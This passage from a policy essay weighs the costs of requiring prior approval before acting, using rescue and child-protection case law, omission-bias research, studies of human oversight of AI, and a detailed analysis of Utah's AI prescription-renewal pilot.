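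In *Ross v. United States* (1990), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered a real blocked rescue. In August 1985, twelve-year-old William Ross fell into Lake Michigan from a breakwater at Waukegan, Illinois. According to his mother's complaint, two lifeguards, two firefighters and a police officer arrived with rescue equipment within ten minutes, and two civilian scuba divers offered to help. But the county allowed only the city fire department's divers to attempt such rescues. A deputy sheriff ordered everyone to stop, threatened to arrest the civilian divers and positioned his boat to block them. The authorised divers recovered William twenty minutes after the first rescuers arrived, and he died the next morning.

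As in K.W.'s case, the court had to assume that the allegations were true, including that William would otherwise have lived. It dismissed the claim against the city, which had no constitutional duty to rescue him, but let the claims against the county and the deputy go ahead. The Seventh Circuit said a government that cuts off private help must provide a real alternative, and it saw no rational reason to prefer "authorized" rescuers who were farther away and no more competent.

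English courts draw a similar line between making matters worse and failing to help. They held one fire brigade liable for turning off a sprinkler system that would have saved a building, but did not hold others liable for failing to prevent or put out a fire. *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a UK Supreme Court decision, was harder to classify. Martin Kendall had crashed on black ice and was waving at other drivers to warn them. The police arrived, and Kendall left in an ambulance. The officers put out a warning sign and swept up debris, then removed the sign and drove off with the ice still on the road. Less than half an hour later, two drivers died in a collision there.

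The court accepted for the purposes of the appeal that Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if the police hadn't come, but it held that they owed the later victims no duty of care. The police had not told him to stop. 39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024) lists preventing someone else from helping as an exception to the usual rule that people aren't liable for failing to help. An approval rule is more like the deputy's order than the arrival of the police in *Tindall*, because it deliberately stops people who are ready to act.

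But everyone at the lake knew that a drowning boy needed rescuing, whereas nobody knows whether a proposed removal is a rescue or a mistake until someone reviews it. A rule that blocks a hundred proposals, half of them unwarranted, prevents fifty rescues and fifty harms. The comparison with Ross is therefore strongest when almost every proposed action is warranted, or when the reviewer has no better information than the person asking.

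### Is anyone entitled to help from an unauthorised rescuer?

A defender of approval rules can answer that nobody has a right to be saved by someone who lacks authority to act. A patient can't demand an operation from an unlicensed surgeon, even one whose diagnosis is correct. Likewise, a caseworker has the power to take a child only because the law grants it. If the law grants that power only once a judge approves, the caseworker has no power before then for the rule to take away. On this view, the rule sets the terms on which the state offers help and doesn't block a rescue.

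This answer works against a claim that a particular person must help, but William Ross's mother objected to the deputy stopping people who were willing to help. Governments may still have good reasons to stop willing people. Untrained swimmers can drown, and an unlicensed surgeon may kill more patients than he saves. An earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, *Ross v. United States*, accepted that preventing a private rescue might sometimes be lawful, but noted that the alleged policy made no exception for emergencies. The case for requiring authority therefore depends on how many mistakes the requirement prevents and how many rescues it delays, and we can't work out either number just from knowing that somebody lacks authority.

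The defender's answer is better when only the agency's own employee could carry out the rescue. Even then, the state has usually forbidden everyone else to act. A neighbour who hears a child screaming can't lawfully take the child home for good. If the state reserves that power for itself and then makes its staff wait, it is partly responsible for nobody else being able to help.

When the agent is software, it is unclear whose freedom the doctrine protects. Frances Kamm argues that reasons against doing harm based on the victim's moral status apply to machine agents as much as to people, but reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not. If a machine is ready to help, requiring it to do so doesn't use up its own life or belongings. But the machine has no right to act either, so if an approval rule stops it from helping, the person with a complaint is the one it could have helped.

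### DeShaney and Z: two answers for abused children

Joshua DeShaney's case brought the dispute about reserved power to the US Supreme Court. Officials in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, first heard in January 1982 that Joshua's father was hitting him. A year later, a hospital reported his bruises, and a court placed him in the hospital's temporary custody. After three days, a team of professionals decided there was too little evidence to keep him in custody, and he went home. A caseworker visited monthly, recorded further injuries to his head and did nothing more. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him into a coma, leaving him with permanent brain damage.

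In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the county had not violated Joshua DeShaney's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from his father's abuse. The majority held that the Due Process Clause limits what the state may do to people but doesn't generally require it to protect them from each other. That duty arises when the state restrains someone's freedom, as it does with prisoners. The majority found that taking Joshua into custody for three days didn't create such a duty, because sending him home left him no worse off than if the state had never acted.

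Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority had started in the wrong place. Wisconsin had set up a system that sent every suspicion of abuse to one department. Neighbours, police and hospital staff had passed on what they knew, and they would naturally assume their job was done. If a state cuts off other sources of help and then refuses to help, Brennan wrote, "it cannot wash its hands of the harm". This argument is weak on causation, because Wisconsin had not stopped anyone in the way the deputy stopped the divers, and it is hard to know what the neighbours would have done without the department.

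The European Court of Human Rights reached a different result in *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001). An English local authority first received reports about four siblings in October 1987. Over the next four and a half years, professionals heard that the children were taking food from school bins, sleeping on soiled bedding and spending long periods shut in their rooms. The professionals met repeatedly but left the children at home. The children went into emergency foster care in 1992, after their mother said she would batter them if they stayed with her. A child psychiatrist called it the worst case of neglect and emotional abuse she had seen, and thought the delay had left at least three of the children with serious psychological disturbance.

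The court found that the United Kingdom had violated the children's right not to suffer inhuman or degrading treatment. States must take reasonable steps to prevent such treatment when they know or ought to know about it, even if private individuals inflict it. The British government didn't dispute the violation, so the judges had little need to consider how much delay the Convention allows in less clear cases.

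The rulings differ partly because the Due Process Clause forbids states to deprive people of life and liberty, whereas the European Convention also obliges states to secure people's rights. Neither court was deciding whether allowing harm is morally as bad as doing it. The US Supreme Court said Wisconsin's voters could make officials liable for failing to act, and the European standard of reasonable steps doesn't require officials to treat the errors of acting and waiting alike. In both cases, the professionals themselves decided not to remove the children in time, so neither family suffered because a caseworker who wanted to act was waiting for approval.

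European law also protects families from the hasty removal of children. In the European Court of Human Rights' *P., C. and S. v. the United Kingdom* (2002), parents complained that the authorities had taken their daughter at birth. Agencies in Europe can therefore face claims both for removing a child too hastily and for waiting too long, while American caseworkers, like the one in K.W.'s case, face constitutional claims mainly for acting.

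### Do people judge harmful actions more harshly?

Omission bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to prefer harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested it in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and participants stated the highest risk of death from the vaccine they would accept for their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept anything up to nearly 10 in 10,000. Many people set a much lower limit, and the average among those who were reluctant was about 5 in 10,000. Some explained that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but less responsible, or not responsible at all, for a death from flu.

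That average implies a k of about 2. But Quinn's argument does little to support the doctrine of doing and allowing here, because the same child faces both risks. Parents who refuse a vaccine that halves their child's risk of death are not protecting the child from being used for the benefit of others.

Later researchers disagreed about how common the bias is. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that ambiguous questions had produced much of the effect. When they reworded the questions, they found no general tendency to avoid vaccination. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 and found the bias again in new experiments, though some participants leaned towards action. A 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval (0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger when people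 judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. People may therefore condemn an official for a harmful action even if they would have taken the same risk.

Judgements also shift with wording. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants chose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one plan was described as certain to save 200, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as leaving 400 certain to die, only 22 percent did. Critics of the doctrine take this as a sign that our intuitions about doing and allowing depend on what we treat as the starting point. Kamm replies that the distinction survives when everyone faces a loss. In her example, it would be wrong to drive over one healthy person to get five others to hospital in time for an antidote, even though the five would otherwise lose their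 lives too. Her reply is persuasive for running someone over, but an approval rule is much easier to redescribe, because supporters can call a delayed treatment a benefit the patient doesn't have yet and critics can call it a loss the rule imposed.

### Are officials blamed more for acting or for waiting?

If omission bias decided who gets the blame, officials would always be safer waiting. Drug regulators have often complained of this pressure to wait. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, said in a 1974 speech that he couldn't find one congressional investigation into a failure to approve a new drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will demand too much evidence, even if patients would accept more risk.

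In child protection, by contrast, the pressure can be to act. After the death of Peter Connelly, a London toddler known to social services, became national news in 2008, English councils applied to take many more children into care. But in 1987, an inquiry had examined the opposite scandal in Cleveland, in the north of England, where the authorities had removed large numbers of children on suspicion of sexual abuse. Its report described "a delicate and difficult line" between acting too soon and too late.

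When the children in the Z case sued in England, the House of Lords refused to let them claim damages for negligence, partly because of how officials might react. Lord Browne-Wilkinson feared that if councils could be liable for careless removals, staff would postpone urgent ones to gather more facts, and abused children would suffer. Liability for leaving children at home could instead encourage needless removals. He offered no measurements of either effect. A rise in care applications after a scandal doesn't show how many of the extra removals were mistaken.

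Officials can be blamed for doing too little even when they are not legally liable. The officers in *Tindall* owed the dead driver no duty of care, but a police tribunal found two of them guilty of misconduct and the third of gross misconduct for doing too little. An official deciding whether to wait may worry more about losing their job than about losing a lawsuit.

Drug regulators and child protection agencies face opposite pressures, probably because blame follows the victims people can see. A patient killed by a drug's side effects can be identified, and the medical record points to the drug. Someone who would have lived if the FDA had approved a medicine sooner usually looks like any other patient who died of the disease. In child protection, a child killed at home makes the front page, while confidentiality rules largely hide the suffering of a child wrongly placed in care. When AIDS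 patients protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, they made the victims of waiting visible, and the agency came under pressure to act faster.

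## Does human review catch enough errors to justify the wait?

A reviewer who can't tell warranted actions from unwarranted ones isn't worth waiting for, even if doing harm is far worse than allowing it. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewer catches unwarranted actions, how often they block warranted ones, and how long the review takes. Agencies more commonly publish how often reviewers agreed with whoever proposed the action, which is easy to collect but doesn't measure any of these.

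### Why agreement doesn't measure accuracy

Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 prescription renewals, of which 30 are unsafe. A doctor approves 910 and holds back 90, so the doctor agrees with the machine 91 percent of the time. That could describe a very good reviewer or a useless one:

| Renewals the doctor holds back | Catch rate | Wrongful block rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 unsafe ones and 60 safe ones | 100% | 6.2% |
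| 90 chosen at random | 9% | 9% |
| 90 safe ones | 0% | 9.3% |

To tell these doctors apart, researchers need a way to identify unsafe renewals that doesn't rely on the doctor's own verdict. They can plant known errors among the cases, ask a separate panel of experts to judge them, or follow what happens to the patients. Following patients works better for the renewals the doctor approved, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the doctor had approved the refused renewals.

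Disagreement doesn't show who was wrong, either. Doctronic, a company whose AI answers medical questions, compared its system with doctors in 500 urgent-care video appointments. The system's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of cases. Experts reviewed the mismatches and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1 percent of them, so it would have been wrong to count every mismatch as a mistake by the AI. The company's founders helped write the study, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription, but the problem of scoring disagreements is the same.

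### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Many governments have assumed that human reviewers catch enough errors. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They follow some of an algorithm's bad advice and reject some of its good advice, and their presence can make a faulty system look safe.

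A later paper, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier, and a stronger system leaves fewer mistakes to catch. A reviewer who is worse at the task can still help if they have information the system lacks, such as how a patient looked last week.

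Reviewers also differ a great deal in accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 percent did better. So requiring prior human approval could reduce or increase mistakes, depending on the reviewer.

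A randomised trial from 2025 tested the opposite failure, accepting bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and could ignore the advice. For half of them, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 percent for doctors who received sound advice. The trial shows that doctors still missed some of the planted errors, but it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better alone.

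A reviewer's skill may also fade. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. Doctors were not assigned at random, so other changes may explain the drop. But if the effect is real, a catch rate measured in the first months of a scheme could overstate the rate in later years.

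None of these studies measured how long the reviewers took or what happened to anyone waiting for them. A pilot in Utah could in principle measure both accuracy and delay, because it first requires prior approval of an AI system's decisions and later drops that requirement.

### How Utah's pilot works

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, state officials and Doctronic signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once for up to 12 more.

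A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity online and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. If everything seems in order, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The system can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

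The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

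1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

In the pilot's first phase, reviewers approve decisions before they take effect. In the second they check every decision afterward, and in the third they check only a sample afterward. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewers check 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to check every decision.

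Press reports also disagreed about the first phase. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement specifies 250 patients in total. Its list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so the press version would require at least 2,250 checks. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, many drugs may come up once or not at all before doctors stop approving renewals in advance, unless patients each renew several drugs.

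A group of 250 patients is also too small to rule out rare but serious errors. Even if doctors found none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. If they found none in 1,250 patients, it could still be as high as 0.24 percent. These figures assume that the doctors would recognise every serious error.

### The argument from missed medication

Utah justifies the pilot by arguing that running out of medicine harms people. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with not taking medicine as prescribed. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can handle a request in minutes. By one estimate, 22 percent of the state's adults have no regular primary care provider, so they may have nobody to ask for a renewal.

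The figure of 125,000 deaths is little help in estimating how many quicker renewals would prevent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but his 30 percent includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals wouldn't lower the price.

People who skip their medicine also differ from people who take it. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American heart trial, about 15 percent of the placebo patients who took their pills regularly died within five years, compared with 28 percent of those who didn't. The pills did nothing, so the gap must come from other differences between the patients. Such differences probably explain part of the link between missed medicine and death.

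Utah also lets pharmacists give patients who run out an emergency refill of most medicines without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or for the amount last dispensed. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy mentions this rule to show that pharmacists already renew medicines with little information. But the rule also weakens the argument from missed medication, because a patient who can get another month's supply is in much less danger while waiting for a doctor. The reduction in danger depends on how many patients know to ask for a refill and whether their pharmacist agrees.

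The missed-medication argument supports offering the service much more strongly than it supports dropping the doctor's approval. A patient who would otherwise wait six weeks for an appointment saves nearly six weeks by using the AI, even if a doctor takes a day to approve its decision. Dropping the approval would save only that one day. For most drugs on the list, a day's wait does little harm if the patient applies before running out, though it could matter to someone who has already run out of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots.

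### What did the first five months show?

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

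The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or the need for new tests. Doctors considered 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious. Out of every 1,000 requests, the results were therefore roughly:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and the doctor wanted more information | 65 |
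| AI passed the case on and the doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI passed the case on and the doctor thought this too cautious | 87 |

These are proportions, not counts of requests, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180 of them, and the margin of error on the 91 percent would be about plus or minus 4 percentage points.

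When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. In 97 percent of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate, and in the other 3 percent neither would approve it on the information available.

The 97 percent figure makes the AI look better than a fair test would. A second doctor checked only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had also checked the renewals the first had approved and questioned 9 percent of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83 percent of the AI's recommendations.

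The second opinions suggest that the first doctors were often too cautious. If the second doctor was always right, about two thirds of the first doctors' questions were unnecessary, and they delayed about two warranted renewals for every unwarranted one they held up. A request for more information isn't a refusal, though, so the harm to those patients would depend on how long they waited for an answer. If the second doctors were careless, the first doctors' caution was right and the 97 percent figure is too high.

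The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable standard for marginal cases, on which competent doctors differ, but two doctors can also make the same mistake. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the AI and both doctors could all approve a dangerous renewal, which the state would record as full agreement.

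Surescripts might not reveal such a mistake, because it lists the medicines a patient has collected but not blood pressure readings, laboratory results or a doctor's notes. A hospital may have stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy's records. The system also doesn't alert the doctor who originally prescribed the drug, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), so the person most likely to notice the mistake may never hear of the renewal.

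Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where the AI and the doctor disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". If those ratings are right, most of the mistakes that doctors stopped were not very dangerous, which weakens the case for making patients wait. But the ratings leave out any danger that both the AI and the doctor missed. And because a doctor had to approve every renewal, the absence of reported serious incidents doesn't show how safe the AI would be alone.

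All the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 11 of the state medical board's 14 members asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or notice that the drug no longer works. Without that check, patients could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

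State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors and other specialists had examined the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

The reply answers the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later ones. Officials defended the pilot's safety by pointing to the doctors' approval, which the pilot is supposed to phase out. They did say Doctronic must show consistent safety before each new phase. But the main evidence from the first phase is the agreement rate, and the American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that such rates aren't enough to show the system is safe to use on its own. The college urged the board to oppose automatic renewals until there was independent evidence.

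The board's argument also has a gap, because it describes how doctors should renew prescriptions rather than how they do. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor covering for a colleague in many clinics works through a queue of requests and approves them without looking closely at recent tests. The office admits that there are few precise figures on how thorough these reviews are. If they are often cursory, they may catch only a small share of errors, and an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than ordinary renewal by a doctor. Nobody has compared the two in Utah.

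Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that an expiring prescription also gives doctors a reason to call a patient in and check for other problems. A catch rate doesn't measure this benefit, and a patient may lose the check-up even if the AI's decision about the drug is correct. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew each drug without seeing a clinician, which should preserve some of these visits.

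The critics found weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed or accepted. Doctronic's staff and several Utah clinicians reviewed the drug list before launch and left in flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing it. The office also wanted the AI to ask patients on certain anticoagulants about bleeding and to refuse to renew short courses of steroids. By the June board meeting, the state had removed one drug.

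The office proposed requiring recent laboratory tests for some of the other drugs. A patient taking chlorthalidone, a pill for high blood pressure, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. This is hard to reconcile with the office's statement that the list excludes drugs that need routine tests. The office had used that statement to argue that the AI didn't need patients' full medical records.

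The office considered requiring those records, or a free video appointment, for renewal. It decided that Doctronic should offer both but let patients decline, because a strict rule would exclude some of the people with the least access to a doctor. Letting patients decline might prevent errors of waiting, but the AI, and any doctor who reviews its decision, will know least about these patients.

The Utah Medical Board ratified its letter unanimously on May 21, with two members who had not signed it voting in favor. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in June it discussed forming a joint working group with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The board and the office have since set up the group.

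In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. But in August, seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. The state has also allowed other companies to run pilots. One of them, Legion, also renews prescriptions, but its agreement counts the first 250 requests rather than patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors. Evidence about Doctronic's renewals won't show how well doctors catch mistakes in new prescriptions, where they have no earlier doctor's decision to rely on.

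### What the pilot leaves unmeasured

Utah's published results don't show what share of unsafe requests the doctors catch. Nobody has reported planting unsafe requests among the real ones to see whether the doctors stop them, or checking the approved renewals against patients' full records. The independent evaluation may do some of this. It is also unknown how often the doctors wrongly block safe requests, although the second opinions suggest that they sometimes do.

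The results also don't include how long patients waited for a doctor's approval. The agreement lists the time from request to pharmacy as a benchmark only in the third phase, when most renewals no longer wait for a doctor. Unless Doctronic also reports that time for the first phase, the state won't be able to say how much time removing prior approval saved.

The largest omission is the harm to patients who go without medicine, which was the main reason for the pilot. At launch, the state promised to track whether patients took their medicine and got it on time. After three months, officials had no robust evidence of benefits because they had left most of those measurements to later phases. The agreement's benchmarks include a satisfaction score, but not how many days patients go without medicine or how many end up in hospital.

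The agreement's reporting rules cover errors of acting more closely than errors of waiting. Doctronic must tell the state about any harm it learns of that results from a renewal. It must also pass on complaints, but the agreement doesn't specifically require it to look for harm from a delay or refusal. For example, a patient might give up on a renewal after the AI asks for a blood test, stop taking blood pressure tablets and have a stroke a year later. If the reviewing doctor agreed that the test was needed, that patient would appear in the results as an appropriate referral.

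## Which arrangements reduce both errors?

Utah plans to stop having doctors approve every renewal and instead have a sample checked afterwards, which would reduce errors of waiting but could increase errors of acting. Other arrangements can reduce one error without adding much of the other, usually by limiting how long a mistaken action lasts or how much it affects, or by getting an answer sooner.

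### Acting at once for a limited time

In England and Wales, section 46 of the Children Act 1989 lets a police officer take a child to safety without asking a court if the officer has reasonable cause to believe that the child is otherwise likely to suffer significant harm. The officer must tell the parents and the local authority as soon as reasonably practicable. A designated officer must look into the case and release the child unless there is still reasonable cause to expect significant harm. Police protection can last no more than 72 hours.

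Children's services then need a court order to keep the child away from home, unless the parents agree. According to Child Law Advice, an emergency protection order lasts up to 8 days, and a court can extend it to a total of 15.

The child doesn't have to stay in danger while a judge reads the papers, and a mistaken removal lasts only a few days if the later checks work. Let s be the harm of a wrongful removal that ends at the first review. If the reviewer is equally accurate before and after the removal, provisional action beats waiting for approval when:

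pd(1 − b)W > (1 − p)cs

The left side is the harm that prompt action prevents, and the right side is the brief harm to people whose removal the reviewer reverses. In the earlier example, the reviewer catches 60 percent of unwarranted actions, 90 percent of proposed actions are warranted, and the two errors are equally bad. If three days of needless separation are a fiftieth as bad as a lasting wrongful removal, provisional action is better whenever the chance of harm during the approval window is above 0.14 percent.

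Those three days may be worse than that for a small child. Russell Webster's *Police protection* summarises a November 2025 briefing by the Centre for Justice Innovation, which asked police forces where they keep these children. Seven forces had no dedicated space and used places such as canteens or witness rooms.

### Paying disability claimants before the decision

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) also acts provisionally. It can pay some applicants for Supplemental Security Income before it decides whether they are disabled, if the evidence shows a high probability that they are. Under SSA's *Presumptive Disability and Blindness* (1980), these payments last for up to six months and don't count as overpayments if the agency later finds that the person isn't disabled. Most people whose claims fail therefore don't end up with a debt they can't repay, although the agency can still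 reclaim payments that were wrong for another reason, such as too much income.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Medical Denial Rates for Presumptive Disability Determinations* (2015) found that 422,178 claims led to at least one early payment between fiscal 2010 and 2014, and that the SSA later refused 10.2 percent of them. It refused 8.8 percent on medical grounds and the rest for reasons such as income. Some claimants who were refused on medical grounds won on appeal, so the share who didn't qualify was probably a little lower.

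The medical refusals cost the agency $67.7 million that it couldn't recover, or about $1,800 per refusal. That is about $180 for each successful claimant who got money early.

The refusal rate varied widely by condition. State offices made about nine in ten of the early findings, with these results:

| Condition | Claims paid early | Later refused on medical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dependence | 157 | 80% |
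| Alcohol dependence | 218 | 67% |
| Asthma | 2,388 | 24% |
| Learning disorder | 2,635 | 23% |
| Epilepsy | 2,769 | 22% |
| All conditions | 383,333 | 8.5% |

The inspectors recommended that the agency look again at conditions with unusually high refusal rates. That makes sense for drug dependence, where the agency later refused four claims in five. But for asthma, it refused only about one claim on medical grounds for every three it didn't. By the threshold rule, ending early payments for asthma would be right only if paying one ineligible person were more than three times as bad as leaving an eligible person without the money.

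Only 14.4 percent of successful claimants received early payments, so the scheme leaves out most of the people it could help. The payments can also run out too soon, because they stop after the sixth month even if the agency hasn't decided, according to SSA's *When presumptive payments begin and end*. If a decision took 226 days, the average for fiscal 2025, someone who got the first payment soon after applying would have gone about a month without payments before the decision, though people with obvious and severe conditions probably get a decision faster than average.

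### What should happen if nobody answers?

An agency can set its reviewers a deadline and decide in advance what happens if they miss it. Suppose they miss it on 100 requests, 90 of which are warranted. Proceeding by default would allow 10 unwarranted actions, while stopping by default would prevent 90 warranted ones. By the threshold rule, the agency should proceed by default if the chance that an unanswered request is warranted is above A/(A + W).

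That chance may be lower than it is for requests in general. Reviewers who deal with the easy cases first leave the doubtful ones until last, so a rule that lets unanswered requests proceed can let through the actions that most needed a check. It also gives applicants a reason to send in more requests than the reviewers can read. If unanswered requests are blocked instead, an understaffed office can refuse people by failing to answer them, as happened to the federal prisoners who died waiting. The 30-day rule that now lets prisoners go to a judge avoids both problems, because the judge can decide a request that officials haven't answered.

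European law uses both defaults for AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include some that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
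- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- halt the system, for example with a stop button.

These requirements don't oblige anyone to approve each action. A system that proceeds unless somebody stops it can meet them, provided that the person can really stop it. Bauer (2026) goes further in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, arguing that Article 14 doesn't require a human to be present, only to be able to override the system.

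In remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If they don't answer, the default is to do nothing. EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, even though a false match in those areas could do serious harm.

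An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027. Even then, the power to override will prevent irreversible harm only if someone notices the mistake in time and is willing to act. The EDPS warns that operators may avoid overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

### Approving a class of cases in advance

A standing medical order is a set of instructions, signed by a doctor, that lets nurses give a particular treatment to anyone who meets set criteria. For example, a nurse can give a flu vaccine to any adult with no record of a severe allergic reaction to it. Patients don't have to wait for a doctor, and the doctor approves the treatment once instead of hundreds of times. But somebody has to keep the criteria up to date, and a badly chosen criterion leads to the same mistake with every patient who meets it.

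Social Security's local field offices work in a similar way. Their staff take applications and leave the medical decision to the state offices, but they can approve early payments for 15 conditions that are easy to see or confirm. The agency later refused 11.1 percent of the field offices' cases on medical grounds, compared with 8.5 percent of the state offices' cases, even though the state offices have wider discretion. Two entries on the list, symptomatic HIV or AIDS and low birth weight, accounted for $4.6 million of the $7.4 million that the agency couldn't recover from the field offices' cases. A written list has the advantage that the agency can correct such an entry for every office at once.

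Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, wants armed forces to use advance approval for AI weapons. His example is soldiers who have heard that a white van may be a threat and then see one. He argues that officials should decide beforehand how much risk to civilians is acceptable, because a stressed operator who knows no more than the machine won't weigh the two errors any better. He adds that a tired human may also fail to cope with a situation that is too unusual for the machine.

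Santoro's argument is persuasive when the operator has the same data as the machine. It is weaker when the operator has just watched children climb out of the van and the machine has not detected them. He would still have people monitor the system and step in if it seemed to be failing generally, but that may come too late to prevent the first such mistake.

### An approver on call

An urgent lane keeps prior approval but shortens the wait. In Canada's Northwest Territories, someone who needs an emergency protection order calls a toll-free number, and shelter staff arrange a hearing with a justice of the peace. *The Nature of Emergency Protection Orders in the Northwest Territories, Canada* (2021) reports an average of 73 applications a year between 2014 and 2018. Two thirds came from outside the capital, where it would be hard to reach a courthouse quickly. The main drawback is that somebody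 must stay available when there may be nothing to decide, but any queue needs such spare time to keep waits short.

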